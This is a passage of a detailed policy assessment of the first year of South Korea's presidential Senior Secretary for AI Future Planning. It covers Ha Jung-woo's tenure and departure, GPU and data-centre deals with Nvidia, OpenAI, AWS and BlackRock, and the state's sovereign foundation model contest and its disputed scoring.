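# South Korea's Senior Secretary for AI Future Planning: Assessments of the First Year

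## The post, its holders and its first year

The Senior Secretary for AI Future Planning is an aide to the president of South Korea who coordinates government policy on artificial intelligence (AI), science and technology, population and climate. President Lee Jae-myung created the post in June 2025, days after taking office, as part of an effort to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The first holder, Ha Jung-woo, came from the internet company Naver. He started on 15 June 2025 and left on 28 April 2026 to run for parliament, but lost. The post was vacant for four months, until the president named Lee Hae-min, a member of parliament who had worked at Google.

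The first holder did not serve a full year, and on the post's first anniversary, in mid-June 2026, it had been empty for almost seven weeks. Several public bodies, as well as companies, were shaping Korean AI policy at the same time, so a result announced by the presidential office was not necessarily the Senior Secretary's work. This makes the record harder to judge than the short tenure and the vacancy do.

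### What a senior secretary can do

Senior secretaries are among the president's highest-ranking assistants. A president can create such a post without legislation and fill it without a confirmation hearing. Senior secretaries coordinate the ministries on the president's behalf and push his initiatives, but do not run a ministry themselves. Because they see him often, they can have as much influence as a minister.

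Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, announced the new office on 6 June 2025, Lee Jae-myung's third day as president. The office was to foster the AI industry, advance high technology and deal with population decline and the climate crisis, according to Bizhankook's *President Lee Jae-myung Appoints Policy Chief Kim Yong-beom and Senior Secretaries*. The Asia Business Daily reported in *National Situation Room Expanded as Control Tower* that the reorganisation would take effect through steps such as amending regulations.

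The Korea Times noted at the appointment that the Senior Secretary reports to the president through the chief of staff for policy, who oversees economic and social policy in the presidential office. Kim Yong-beom, a former vice finance minister, was chief of staff for policy throughout Ha's tenure as Senior Secretary. He resigned in September 2026 amid criticism of his economic policies, and on 1 October the president replaced him with Ha Joon-kyung, until then the senior secretary for economic growth, as Yi (2026) reported in *President appoints economic growth secretary as new policy chief*. Both posts have changed hands since the first year.

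Four secretaries work under the post, one each for national AI policy, science and technology research, population policy, and climate, environment and energy (정, 2026). 정's column, *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다* ("The Senior Secretary for AI Future Planning is not just an 'AI secretary'"), appeared the day after Lee Hae-min's nomination and warned the new holder that people had come to see everything in the office as existing for the sake of AI. 정 wrote that basic research needs planning over a decade and that neither the low birth rate nor climate damage can wait. The complaint also applies to the assessments, since nearly all the argument over Ha's record concerns AI, and population and climate hardly come up.

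### Ha Jung-woo and the case for sovereign AI

The president wanted someone from industry. On 23 June 2025, eight days after appointing Ha, he nominated Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, as science minister, and Kang said he expected the two to strengthen the country's competitiveness together. Ahn (2025), in *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*, reported how academics explained the choices. Hwang Yong-sik of Sejong University said the president chose experts from companies because the public sector could not develop AI on its own. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University, speaking of Bae, said a generalist or a career bureaucrat would be unsuitable because the field changes week by week and decisions have to be fast.

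Ha was born in 1977 and is from Busan. He earned his degrees in computer science at Seoul National University and joined Naver's research arm in 2015. He led its AI research group from 2017 and its AI Lab from 2020, and later headed the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, where he oversaw HyperCLOVA X, Naver's foundation model (a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses). He was the industry's best-known speaker in Seoul, attending more than 40 events in some months, according to *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration* in The Asia Business Daily. One industry source told the paper that Ha had put "sovereign AI" on the policy agenda.

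Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign models or suppliers. Ha argued for it on cultural and economic grounds. He said foreign models absorb other people's view of Korea. Bizhankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary* gives the example of models that label the East Sea the "Sea of Japan". Training a large model also takes thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI models run, and he held that Korean companies could not afford to compete with American ones on their own. He proposed that the state secure the chips and provide them to domestic AI firms, which would release their models as open source for smaller companies to build on.

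To keep a few large firms from ending up with the chips, Ha argued that the state should own them, so that it could insist on fair distribution and open use. He put more value on catching up quickly and turning known techniques into services that people use than on inventing everything in Korea. He also wanted Korea to lead a coalition of middle powers worried about technological dependence, and a week before his appointment he suggested raising the idea at the coming G7 summit.

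This also suited Naver, which was already selling sovereign AI abroad, beginning with Saudi Arabia and the Philippines. The government took its programme, and the man to run it, from a company with a commercial interest in both, though that does not make the argument wrong. The concern about Naver's interest became more pressing when the company competed for state support in the sovereign model project.

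Ha has since based the argument on a concern about supply. In August 2026 he said that export controls on the most advanced models could return at any time, and cited one that the United States had placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, as Nam (2026) reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. This concern would apply even if every foreign model were correct about the East Sea.

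### Who decides, who pays and who coordinates

According to the Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo*, Ha told lawmakers of the ruling Democratic Party in August 2025 that AI policy was fragmented and that he would organize it around three pillars: a committee chaired by the president, his own office, and the ministries together with local governments. A year later 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, an article on the end of the vacancies, described much the same arrangement, in which the presidential office coordinates across ministries, the National AI Strategy Committee ("the Committee") sets medium- and long-term strategy, and the Ministry of Science and ICT ("the Science Ministry") carries out policy.

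The Committee has the most explicit powers. A presidential decree of 4 September 2025 turned an older, mainly advisory body into one that deliberates and votes on national AI strategy, coordinates policies and projects between ministries, and checks whether ministries have kept their commitments. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), the new Committee has 50 members instead of 45, three vice chairs instead of one, and a full-time vice chair from outside government. Lim Moon-young was the first full-time vice chair and so ran the Committee from day to day. The Korean press has called both the Committee and the Senior Secretary a "control tower", its usual term for whoever coordinates a policy across ministries.

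It is less clear how much the Committee can control. It can decide on a strategy, but the ministries control the programmes and their budgets. Ha described two ways the Committee can influence them in Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026). From 2026 the Committee's evaluation of each ministry's AI policy counts towards that ministry's performance review, and the Committee examines AI proposals while the ministries are drawing up their budgets. Both put pressure on ministries, which want to avoid poor evaluations and doubts about their budget requests. But the evaluations did not count towards performance reviews in 2025, when Ha was settling into the presidential office.

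The Senior Secretary's clearest formal instrument is a council of the ministries' chief AI officers, most of them vice ministers. The national plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), or AI Action Plan, names the Senior Secretary as the council's chair, but under the decree the president picks the chair from among the Committee's members, so the role does not come with the post. The first meeting Lee Hae-min chaired, on 2 October 2026, was only the council's fifth in the thirteen months since the decree, according to 박 (2026), in *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*. Ha has said that the council resolves most of the sharp disagreements between ministries. That may be true, but with so few meetings, much of the bargaining must happen between them, where outsiders cannot see who settled what.

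The Science Ministry carries out AI policy. Its minister, Bae, is also a deputy prime minister, which places him above most of the cabinet. The ministry issued the AI Action Plan jointly with the Committee and runs the sovereign model project, the contest for state-backed Korean foundation models. A Senior Secretary can press for such a programme, shape it and defend it before the president, but the ministry signs the contracts.

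The AI Action Plan shows how hard it is to assign credit, because Ha clearly contributed to it but so did hundreds of other people. It contains 99 action tasks and 326 policy recommendations. According to the plan, the Committee's subcommittees and task forces met about a hundred times in three months, held an overnight debate, and discussed the text in the council that Ha chaired. The draft was finished in November 2025 and the final version in February 2026.

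### Departure, vacancy and succession

The Democratic Party had been urging Ha to stand in a by-election in Busan, his home city. On 26 April 2026 its leader, Jung Chung-rae, met Ha and argued that, as the architect of the top-three policy, he should finish the job by making laws, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Accepts Resignations of Jung Woo Ha and Eunsoo Jeon* (2026). Ha offered his resignation the next day, after sitting in on the president's meeting with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The president accepted it on 28 April. Ha told reporters that he had spent about 318 days in the job and thought he had produced "some meaningful results", according to Financial News' *Ha Jung-woo, Busan Buk-gu-gap...* (2026).

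Ha narrowly lost the vote of 3 June to Han Dong-hoon, a former leader of the conservative People Power Party who ran as an independent after the party expelled him. Han took 42.96 percent to Ha's 41.26 percent. The Korea Times (2026) reported a margin of 1,382 votes. Park Min-shik of the People Power Party came third.

By then the Committee had also lost its full-time vice chair. Lim Moon-young resigned on 12 May to run for a seat in Gwangju, which he won, and Bae took over his duties while still running the ministry. For most of the summer, Bae therefore led two of the three bodies, and the third had no head. In mid-June, 장 (2026), in *[단독] AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다* reported that Lee Ki-hyuk, who ran Amazon Web Services' work with Korean start-ups, had been chosen as Senior Secretary and that Ha would become minister for small businesses, but neither appointment happened.

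On 30 August the president filled both vacancies. Ha returned as standing vice chair of the Committee and Lee Hae-min became Senior Secretary, both formally from 1 September. MLex's *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third* (2026) reports that the president also appointed a presidential secretary on the same day to carry out "megaprojects".

Lee Hae-min worked at Google and was chief product officer of the survey company OpenSurvey before entering parliament for the Rebuilding Korea Party, a smaller party on the president's side of politics. Kim (2026) noted in *Lee Hae-min on nomination as Cheong Wa Dae AI chief* that some observers read the choice as a gesture towards unity between that party and the president's. Lee also sat on the parliamentary committee for science and claims a part in passing the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, and so has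 a record to defend when the law comes up.

### The people giving the verdicts

Industry welcomed Ha's appointment from the start, partly because companies had long asked the state to pay for AI infrastructure. In June 2025 industry sources told The Asia Business Daily that policy would reflect their views more strongly with Ha in the presidential office. Firms that hope to receive public chips or a place in a state contest are well informed about how a programme works, but they are unlikely to criticise the people who run it. Civil society groups and observers abroad mostly have no such benefits to gain, and they tend to judge particular measures, above all the AI Basic Act, by what they do for citizens or require of foreign companies.

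The first round of assessments came when Ha left in late April. The harshest were from the People Power Party, Park and Han, as reported in Financial News's *Ha Jung-woo to Formalize Candidacy Tomorrow* (2026). Park and Han were about to run against him. Criticism from an unnamed official in Ha's own party, reported by Yi (2026) in *Korea's top AI official set for parliament run*, deserves more weight because it went against the speaker's interest. But both allies and opponents mostly judged Ha's decision to leave, and said little about whether the chips had arrived or the models worked.

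President Lee marked his first year in office with a press conference. On 8 June, five days after Ha's defeat and with the post still vacant, his office published the English text as *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Press Conference* (2026). The remarks are the government's own account, in which Lee makes a case for his year.

On 8 September, the Committee's first anniversary, Ha presented its performance report to more than 150 people. He had been standing vice chair for little more than a week and Senior Secretary for over half of the year under review, so he was assessing work he had helped to direct in his previous post. Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* lists the achievements by division. Many are documents, including a manufacturing strategy, a plan for humanoid robots and a roadmap for self-driving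 vehicles. Others are more tangible, such as a catalogue of defence data.

In May 2026 the Committee found 288 of the plan's 326 recommendations, or 88 percent, on schedule, the most exact figure in the official record. *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026), a translation that garbles Bae's name, reported the result. The 31 ministries responsible graded themselves, and experts in the Committee's subcommittees then reviewed the results. Bae, whose ministry was among those under review, chaired the meeting. The figure measures whether ministries were on schedule three months after the plan was adopted, which is a much easier test than whether the policies were working.

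## Compute and investment deals

Between 22 September and 31 October 2025, President Lee's government announced four large deals with American companies: the asset manager BlackRock, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the chip maker Nvidia. Meanwhile, the state was buying GPUs itself and seeking a company to build a National AI Computing Center. Outsiders can check this part of Ha's record more easily than the rest because they can verify whether the chips are delivered and the buildings are built.

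The firmest commitments are the state's chip purchases and the Center, which are publicly funded. AWS and Nvidia announced plans. BlackRock and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding, which are statements of intent that usually don't require either side to spend money.

| Deal | Size | Who pays | Form | Ha's documented part | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock, September 2025 | Pilot of several trillion won expected | BlackRock, through a fund open to Korean firms | Memorandum with the Science Ministry | Briefed the press | Related letter of intent from Vena Group, October 2025 |
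| OpenAI with Samsung and SK, October 2025 | Two data centres, 20 megawatts each at first | Joint ventures of the companies | Memorandum and agreements to explore sites | None in OpenAI's announcement | Still in talks, September 2026 |
| AWS, October 2025 | Over $5 billion by 2031 | AWS | Company pledge | None in press reports | Separate, earlier project in Ulsan under construction |
| Nvidia, October 2025 | 260,000 GPUs | State for 50,000, four companies for 210,000 | Supply plan | Explained and defended it | Nvidia reaffirmed the plan, November 2026 |
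| State GPU purchases, 2025 and 2026 | 13,000 and 9,704 GPUs | State, about 3.6 trillion won | Purchase programmes | Described how users would get access | About 21,000 secured by November 2026, in a converted unit |
| National AI Computing Center | 15,000 chips, 40 megawatts | State and a Samsung SDS consortium, 2.5 trillion won | Public-private company | Described its purpose | Construction began August 2026, completion due 2028 |

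### BlackRock, OpenAI and Amazon

Ha had his clearest public role in the BlackRock deal. President Lee met Larry Fink, BlackRock's chairman, in New York on 22 September 2025, and the Science Ministry signed a memorandum with the company the same day, covering renewable-powered data centres and a plan to make Korea an AI hub for the Asia-Pacific region. Ha briefed reporters and said the project would be open to all Korean companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *BlackRock Chairman Meets President Lee in New York*. The newspaper expected a pilot investment of at least several trillion won in the near future (a trillion won was then worth about $700 million). A joint task force was to work out the details.

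Invest Korea's *Business News* (2025) reported that BlackRock might eventually invest up to tens of trillions of won. In October, Vena Group, a Singapore-based renewable energy company, sent the government a letter of intent to invest about 20 trillion won. MLex's *South Korea gets $13.9bn investment pledge in AI, energy projects from Vena* (2025) reported that the ministries presented the letter as a follow-up to the BlackRock memorandum. A letter of intent is usually no more binding than a memorandum, so the expected sum grew but became no more certain. There has been little sign of the pilot investment since.

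OpenAI's agreements of 1 October 2025, part of its Stargate data-centre programme, followed a meeting at the presidential office between President Lee, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the chairmen of Samsung and SK. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it would "explore" a data centre with SK Telecom, "assess" further capacity with Samsung companies, and "evaluate" sites outside the Seoul area with the Science Ministry, wording that does not commit anyone to build.

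In February 2026 Bae told parliament that OpenAI and its partners were preparing to start construction in March. But SK Telecom, one of the partners, said its own timing was still under review, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres* (2026). The plan was for one centre in South Jeolla province and one in Pohang, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK*. In September Kim Kyung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, said the project was taking longer than expected because the technology had moved so fast that OpenAI now needed a somewhat different data centre from the one it had imagined a year earlier, according to 안 (2026), in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려" [일문일답]*. OpenAI had also paused its Stargate project in Britain in April 2026, citing regulation and the cost of energy, according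 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

AWS made its pledge on 29 October 2025, during the week of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, told President Lee that the company would invest over $5 billion by 2031 in data centres in Incheon and Gyeonggi Province (Financial News, *Amazon.com, Inc. to Invest $5 Billion in AI Data Centers in Incheon*, 2025). Ha was due to attend a different event that day, the signing of a technology memorandum between South Korea and the United States (Financial News, 2025).

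The $5 billion comes on top of more than $4 billion that AWS and SK announced in June 2025 for a data centre in Ulsan, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest Another $5 Billion in South Korea Data Centers* (2025). The Ulsan project is further along than OpenAI's Korean projects. SK Telecom and AWS are building the centre and expect to open it in the second half of 2027. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said in September 2026 that the planned expansion was nearing 900 megawatts, according to Lee's *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts* (2026). Ha took office in June 2025, shortly before the original investment was announced, so he can hardly have arranged it as senior secretary.

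### Whose chips are the 260,000?

On 31 October 2025, Nvidia announced that Korea would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs, the figure people most often connect with Ha's term. The Asia Business Daily's *[Gyeongju APEC] Jensen Huang* valued them at 14 trillion won. Nvidia (2025) allocated about 50,000 to the government, 50,000 each to Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and 60,000 to Naver Cloud. Private companies account for 210,000, or 81 percent.

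The government had already set its target of 50,000 GPUs, along with a goal of 100 trillion won in public and private AI investment, before it appointed Ha, as Bizhankook reported at the time. The state was also already acquiring the 13,000 GPUs that Nvidia counted as the first instalment. The deal therefore did not raise the number of chips the state planned to buy, but it gave Korean buyers a public promise of supply from a manufacturer that, according to Ha, had a two-year backlog of orders.

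In December 2025 Ha told The Asia Business Daily that the companies would use their GPUs according to their own strategies and that the government could not direct them. He said the state could make private investment less risky by creating demand through vouchers and public projects. The Science Ministry later blurred the distinction between public and private GPUs. On 29 May 2026 Bae said that the government would secure 260,000 GPUs by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[AI Powerhouse Dream, Interim Report Card]①AIDC Special Act and GPU Procurement Positive*, but the state's share of that total is only about a fifth.

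Ha said of the deal that a total of 300,000 GPUs put Korea third in the world, behind the United States and China, citing what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told him and others in a closed meeting. But *How 260,000 Nvidia chips could redefine Korea's AI ambitions* (Jo, 2025) reported that Korea had only about 65,000 at the time and that the new chips were to arrive between 2026 and 2030. Ha was comparing Korea's future stock with what other countries already had, although those countries will also be buying chips until 2030.

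Korean technology companies welcomed the deal. Kim Sung-hoon, head of the start-up Upstage, called the number globally competitive and compared it with Meta's 300,000. Upstage was then competing for state support in the sovereign model project, so it stood to gain from more public computing power.

Sceptics asked what Nvidia wanted in return. A columnist in The Asia Business Daily's *[THE VIEW]Read the 'Signal of Strategy' in the Kanbu Meeting* wrote of the "cold calculations" behind Huang's friendly appearance in Korea. Ha told the broadcaster JTBC that Nvidia needed a return on its investment in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and factory equipment, and saw Korea's factories as a promising place to prove the technology. He called this a win for both sides, according to The Asia Business Daily. He answered fears of relying too much on one supplier by saying that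 Korea would buy GPUs now and develop its own AI chips in the longer term.

Delivery of the chips was also uncertain. Two days after the announcement, President Trump said in a television interview that nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced chips. He was answering a question about China, but the Korean press wondered whether allies would also be affected. Concern returned when Huang resigned in November 2026. Science Ministry officials met Nvidia the next day, and Bae reported that the company would supply the 260,000 chips as planned, according to 안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*. Bae gave a figure for the state's chips but not for the companies' chips, which make up four-fifths of the total.

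### What the state has bought

By June 2026 the state was putting its first 13,000 GPUs into use, 26 percent of the 50,000 target and 5 percent of the 260,000. Ha had said in December that start-ups and researchers would get access in the first half of 2026, so this part of the programme ran roughly on time.

However, parliament passed the supplementary budget that paid for these chips on 1 May 2025, five weeks before Lee Jae-myung announced the new post, so Ha cannot claim a part in the funding. He can claim a part in the delivery, because he was in office while Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao installed the GPUs and the Science Ministry designed the system of credits and vouchers for sharing them out.

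The Science Ministry chose the companies for a second GPU purchase on 8 June 2026, when the post was vacant. Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and the start-up Elice Group were to install 9,704 GPUs for 2.08 trillion won, according to 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. Of these, 2,016 were Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation, and the rest were B300s. The first purchase had cost 1.5 trillion won, or about 115 million won per GPU, compared with about 214 million for the second. The newer chips are much faster, but the ministry also blamed higher memory and storage prices for the increase. For 2027 it plans to spend about 4 trillion won on 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, as 최 (2026), in *[단독] 정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인* reported. At that price, each would cost about 400 million won.

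In an updated count in November 2026, Bae said the state had secured about 21,000 of the roughly 35,000 GPUs it plans to buy directly. The remaining 14,000 should arrive by early 2027. Another 15,000 are to come through the National AI Computing Center, for a total of 50,000. The state had therefore reached 42 percent of its target, with four years left until the deadline at the end of 2030.

But Bae's figures for the direct purchases are now in equivalents of the B200, an Nvidia chip of the previous generation, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) put the 2026 purchases at about 19,000 B200 equivalents and reported that Vera Rubin systems had reached Korea. If those purchases are the 9,704 GPUs chosen in June, each counts as almost two. This is a reasonable way to measure computing power, but it lets the government reach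 50,000 with far fewer chips than the original target seemed to require and makes the new figures hard to compare with Nvidia's 260,000.

### The National AI Computing Center

The Center is a data centre in Haenam, in the far southwest, where universities, start-ups and research institutes will be able to rent computing power. It should hold 15,000 AI chips, some of them Korean-made, and draw 40 megawatts. Construction began on 3 August 2026, again during the vacancy, and Bae led the ceremony. The building should be ready in 2028, but Samsung SDS will offer some capacity from its own data centre in 2027, as 한정호 reported for ZDNet Korea.

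The project will cost at least 2.5 trillion won between 2026 and 2030. In June 2026, the Science Ministry, a state investment fund and a consortium led by Samsung SDS set up a joint company to build and run the Center, with Samsung SDS as the largest shareholder. The consortium was the only bidder. The arrangement departs from Ha's earlier argument for state ownership of the chips, since fair access will depend more on the state's agreed terms with a private operator. The government plans vouchers and discounts for small companies and researchers.

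Naver Cloud, Ha's former employer, belongs to the consortium and hosts GPUs from both state purchases. Naver is therefore involved in every part of the public programme, though this may only be because few Korean companies can run chips on this scale.

### Electricity and the data centre act

When Nvidia announced its deal, an industry analyst told Jo that the question was whether Korea could sustain so much computing power as well as build it. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and water for cooling. Raymond Teh, who runs Nvidia's Asia-Pacific business, replied that the company was working closely with the Korean authorities on energy. Huang was more confident and called Korea one of the few countries with enough energy and land for very large data centres.

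The government's main answer is a special act on AI data centres, which parliament passed on 7 May 2026. The act eases the rules on permits, power supply and location. Normally, a large new user of electricity must have its effect on the power grid assessed. To draw construction to the regions, the act exempts data centres below a certain size if they are outside the greater Seoul area. AWS's $5 billion pledge is for Incheon and Gyeonggi, both inside that area, so those centres would not qualify for the exemption.

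The most disputed part of the act concerns power purchase agreements, in which a company buys electricity directly from a generator. Parliament allowed special terms for these agreements only for renewable electricity. Solar and wind power vary with the weather, so a data centre that runs day and night still needs storage or a connection to the grid. The limit fits the plan Ha presented with BlackRock to combine renewable generation with storage and new power lines, but it is less helpful to a company that wants a steady supply soon.

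How much the act will speed up construction depends partly on its enforcement decree, which the law firm Shin & Kim expected in the last quarter of 2026. The government had already widened tax credits for investment in AI data centres in November 2025, while Ha was in office. He left nine days before the act passed. The Committee has since listed incentives for data centres outside the capital region among its own achievements.

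### Verdicts on the chips

The Asia Business Daily's anniversary review rated the GPU purchases and the data centre act as positive steps but found cooperation between ministries slow. At the Committee's anniversary event in September, Ha called GPU supply the most useful result of the year. He said that founders who had struggled with scarce and expensive chips were now very pleased, but conceded that ordinary citizens might not have felt any results yet, according to Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo*. Shin Jin-woo, a professor at the technical university KAIST, strongly agreed, saying that his side had developed a foundation model for robots that outperformed Nvidia's and could do more with more GPUs.

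Like Ha, Shin was not a neutral judge, since he chairs the Committee's subcommittee on technology and infrastructure. His example is still useful because he names something researchers did with computing power. His request for more computing power is somewhat at odds with Bae's comment in May, reported by Digital Today, that he no longer heard researchers complain about a lack of GPUs.

The day after the ministry chose his company for the second purchase, Elice Group head Kim Jae-won said the total cost of infrastructure was still a big hurdle for AI companies, according to 메트로신문's *GPU 1만장 시대 열리지만…AI 기업들 "비용 부담은 여전"* (2026). A company that gets access to GPUs may still have to pay for electricity, storage and operation. Kim wanted the state to offer different kinds of contract, such as cheap use of idle chips for some users and guaranteed capacity for others. His criticism is more credible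 because he had just won public business and had little reason to talk the programme down. The planned vouchers and discounts address part of the problem, but they do not lower the underlying costs.

### Deals made while the post was empty

The largest announcements came after Ha left. On 24 July 2026, President Lee hosted a summit in San Francisco with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Kim Yong-beom, then the chief of staff for policy, announced that Korean and foreign companies had agreed on joint projects, including a semiconductor partnership worth $950 billion. There was no Senior Secretary at the time, so the summit cannot be credited to the post. Ha may have helped indirectly, since Nvidia and OpenAI both made agreements in Korea during his term.

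Private companies were also expanding their own computing capacity. During the president's visit, Naver, Nvidia and the investment firm Brookfield said they would enlarge a planned AI data centre in Sejong from 55 to 200 megawatts (Naver, 2026). In November the conglomerate GS began building a 1.2-gigawatt centre in Donghae, on the east coast, the first Korean AI data centre of that size to reach construction, according to Telecompaper's *GS begins construction of 1.2 GW AI data centre in South Korea*. It will have thirty times the power capacity of the National AI Computing Center. GS had announced the project in June, also during the vacancy, as part of a government programme.

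## The sovereign model project

Ha's plan for sovereign AI had two halves, buying chips and having Korean companies train their own foundation models on them. The government pursued the second half through a contest, the Science Ministry's Independent AI Foundation Model Project. It began in August 2025 with five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, an affiliate of the games company NCSoft. The teams receive state support, mainly GPUs, and submit a new model for each round. After each round the ministry drops the weakest, until two remain.

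### Rules, target and responsibility

Each team had about 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026, and the ministry planned to raise this to about 1,000 for the second half (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The third evaluation is due to select the two finalists in February 2027.

The project aims to build a Korean model with at least 95 percent of the performance of OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to The Asia Business Daily. The newspaper did not specify a test or a version of ChatGPT, which has run on many different models. A Korean model could come close to an old version on a school exam and still be far behind the current one at writing software. In the second round, the ministry ranked the teams against each other, so a team could advance without coming near 95 percent.

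Ha's role was to advocate and coordinate, while the Science Ministry sets the criteria and announces who advances. MLex's *South Korea names first presidential AI secretary, signals shift toward sovereign AI* took his appointment as a sign of where policy was going.

Even the design may be older than Ha's post. Bae said in August 2026 that the system of evaluation and competition was a year and a half old, which would date it to early 2025, before Lee Jae-myung became president. Ha was in office when the ministry chose the five teams and judged the first round, but had left by the second round.

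### What counts as "from scratch"

The ministry wanted models that Korean teams had built "from scratch", and in January 2026 the contestants and their critics disagreed over how much borrowing that allowed in a "national" model. A model consists of a design, the code that runs it, and its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Developers everywhere reuse published designs and code. On a strict reading, a team builds from scratch if it starts with random weights and trains all of them itself.

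Upstage faced the most serious allegation. Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the start-up Sionic AI, said that Upstage's model appeared to derive from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, because some of the two models' weights were very similar. Upstage replied that weights of that kind look alike even in unrelated models. It showed its training records at a public session, and Ko apologised.

Critics pointed to SK Telecom code that resembled code from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. SK Telecom answered that this code was for running the model and that the company had trained the weights itself.

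Naver Cloud conceded that its model's vision encoder, the component that converts images into a form the language model can use, came with trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver said that it had chosen a proven part for practical reasons and that the core of the model was its own. This is an ordinary engineering choice, but it is harder to defend in a contest for independence from foreign models, because a foreign company had trained the part.

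On 15 January the ministry removed NC AI because it had scored too low. It also removed Naver Cloud, which had scored well enough to stay, because the ministry decided that the borrowed weights broke the independence requirement. This left three teams instead of the planned four, so the ministry opened an extra selection. Naver Cloud and NC AI did not try again, and the start-up Motif Technologies took the open place in February. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the mid-contest rule change also drew criticism.

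### Did Ha favour Naver?

Naver's removal while Ha was in the presidential office is good evidence against the charge that he would favour his former employer in the contest. The ministry could have kept the company in, since "from scratch" had no settled meaning and Naver's score was high enough.

Naver could have used the extra selection to return to the project, which might have revived the suspicion, but the company did not do so. The episode is weaker evidence about other parts of AI policy, such as the contracts under which Naver Cloud hosts public GPUs.

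A similar question applies more directly to Bae, who ran LG AI Research until he became minister. His ministry now judges a contest in which LG AI Research is competing. In the second round, LG had the lowest score on the international benchmark and the highest from the expert panel. This is not evidence of interference, since the experts came from outside the ministry and the public panel also ranked LG first. But the second round's procedure was not transparent, and transparency matters more when the minister's former employer is a contestant.

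### The second round

Four teams competed in August 2026 for a score out of 100. Benchmark tests counted for 40 points. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index accounted for 25 of these. A private company in San Francisco compiles the index from nine tests of coding, scientific reasoning, general ability and agent work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The other 15 points came from tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a Korean public agency, on mathematics, safety and the Korean language, among other subjects.

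Ten outside experts awarded 35 points for technology, results and likely impact, and checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence. The last 25 points came from users: 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, as 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

| Team | Score on the index | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
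| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated, although its model ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to the ministry. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, said Motif had shown outstanding technology but had done somewhat worse on usability.

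The experts ranked the four teams in the reverse order of the index, but the users' scores had more effect on the outcome. On benchmarks, Motif scored 4 points higher than LG, the lowest-scoring team to advance, but it scored 2.4 points lower with the experts and 4.8 lower with the users.

The ministry was slow to release these figures. On 18 August it named only the three teams that advanced, and two days later it added the top score for each item. It published the full table on the evening of 27 August, after Motif filed an objection and the other teams agreed to disclosure, according to *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

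### Motif's objection

Motif had at first accepted the result. It changed its mind nine days later, but ruled out joining the third round, as 유 (2026) reported in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*. The company asked how the experts had reached their scores and whether users had known whose model they were testing. The second point matters because Motif is much less well known in Korea than SK Telecom and LG.

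Motif also complained that the scoring formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points. Lee Seung-hyun (2026), an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended this in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* as a sensible correction for an uncertain measure. He noted that the index tests only in English and that its makers warn of its limits. The lead shrank simply because the formula converted a 100-point scale to a 25-point one, and a quarter of 16 is four. Motif's real grievance is with the weight of the index, and the ministry says the teams agreed to the weights beforehand.

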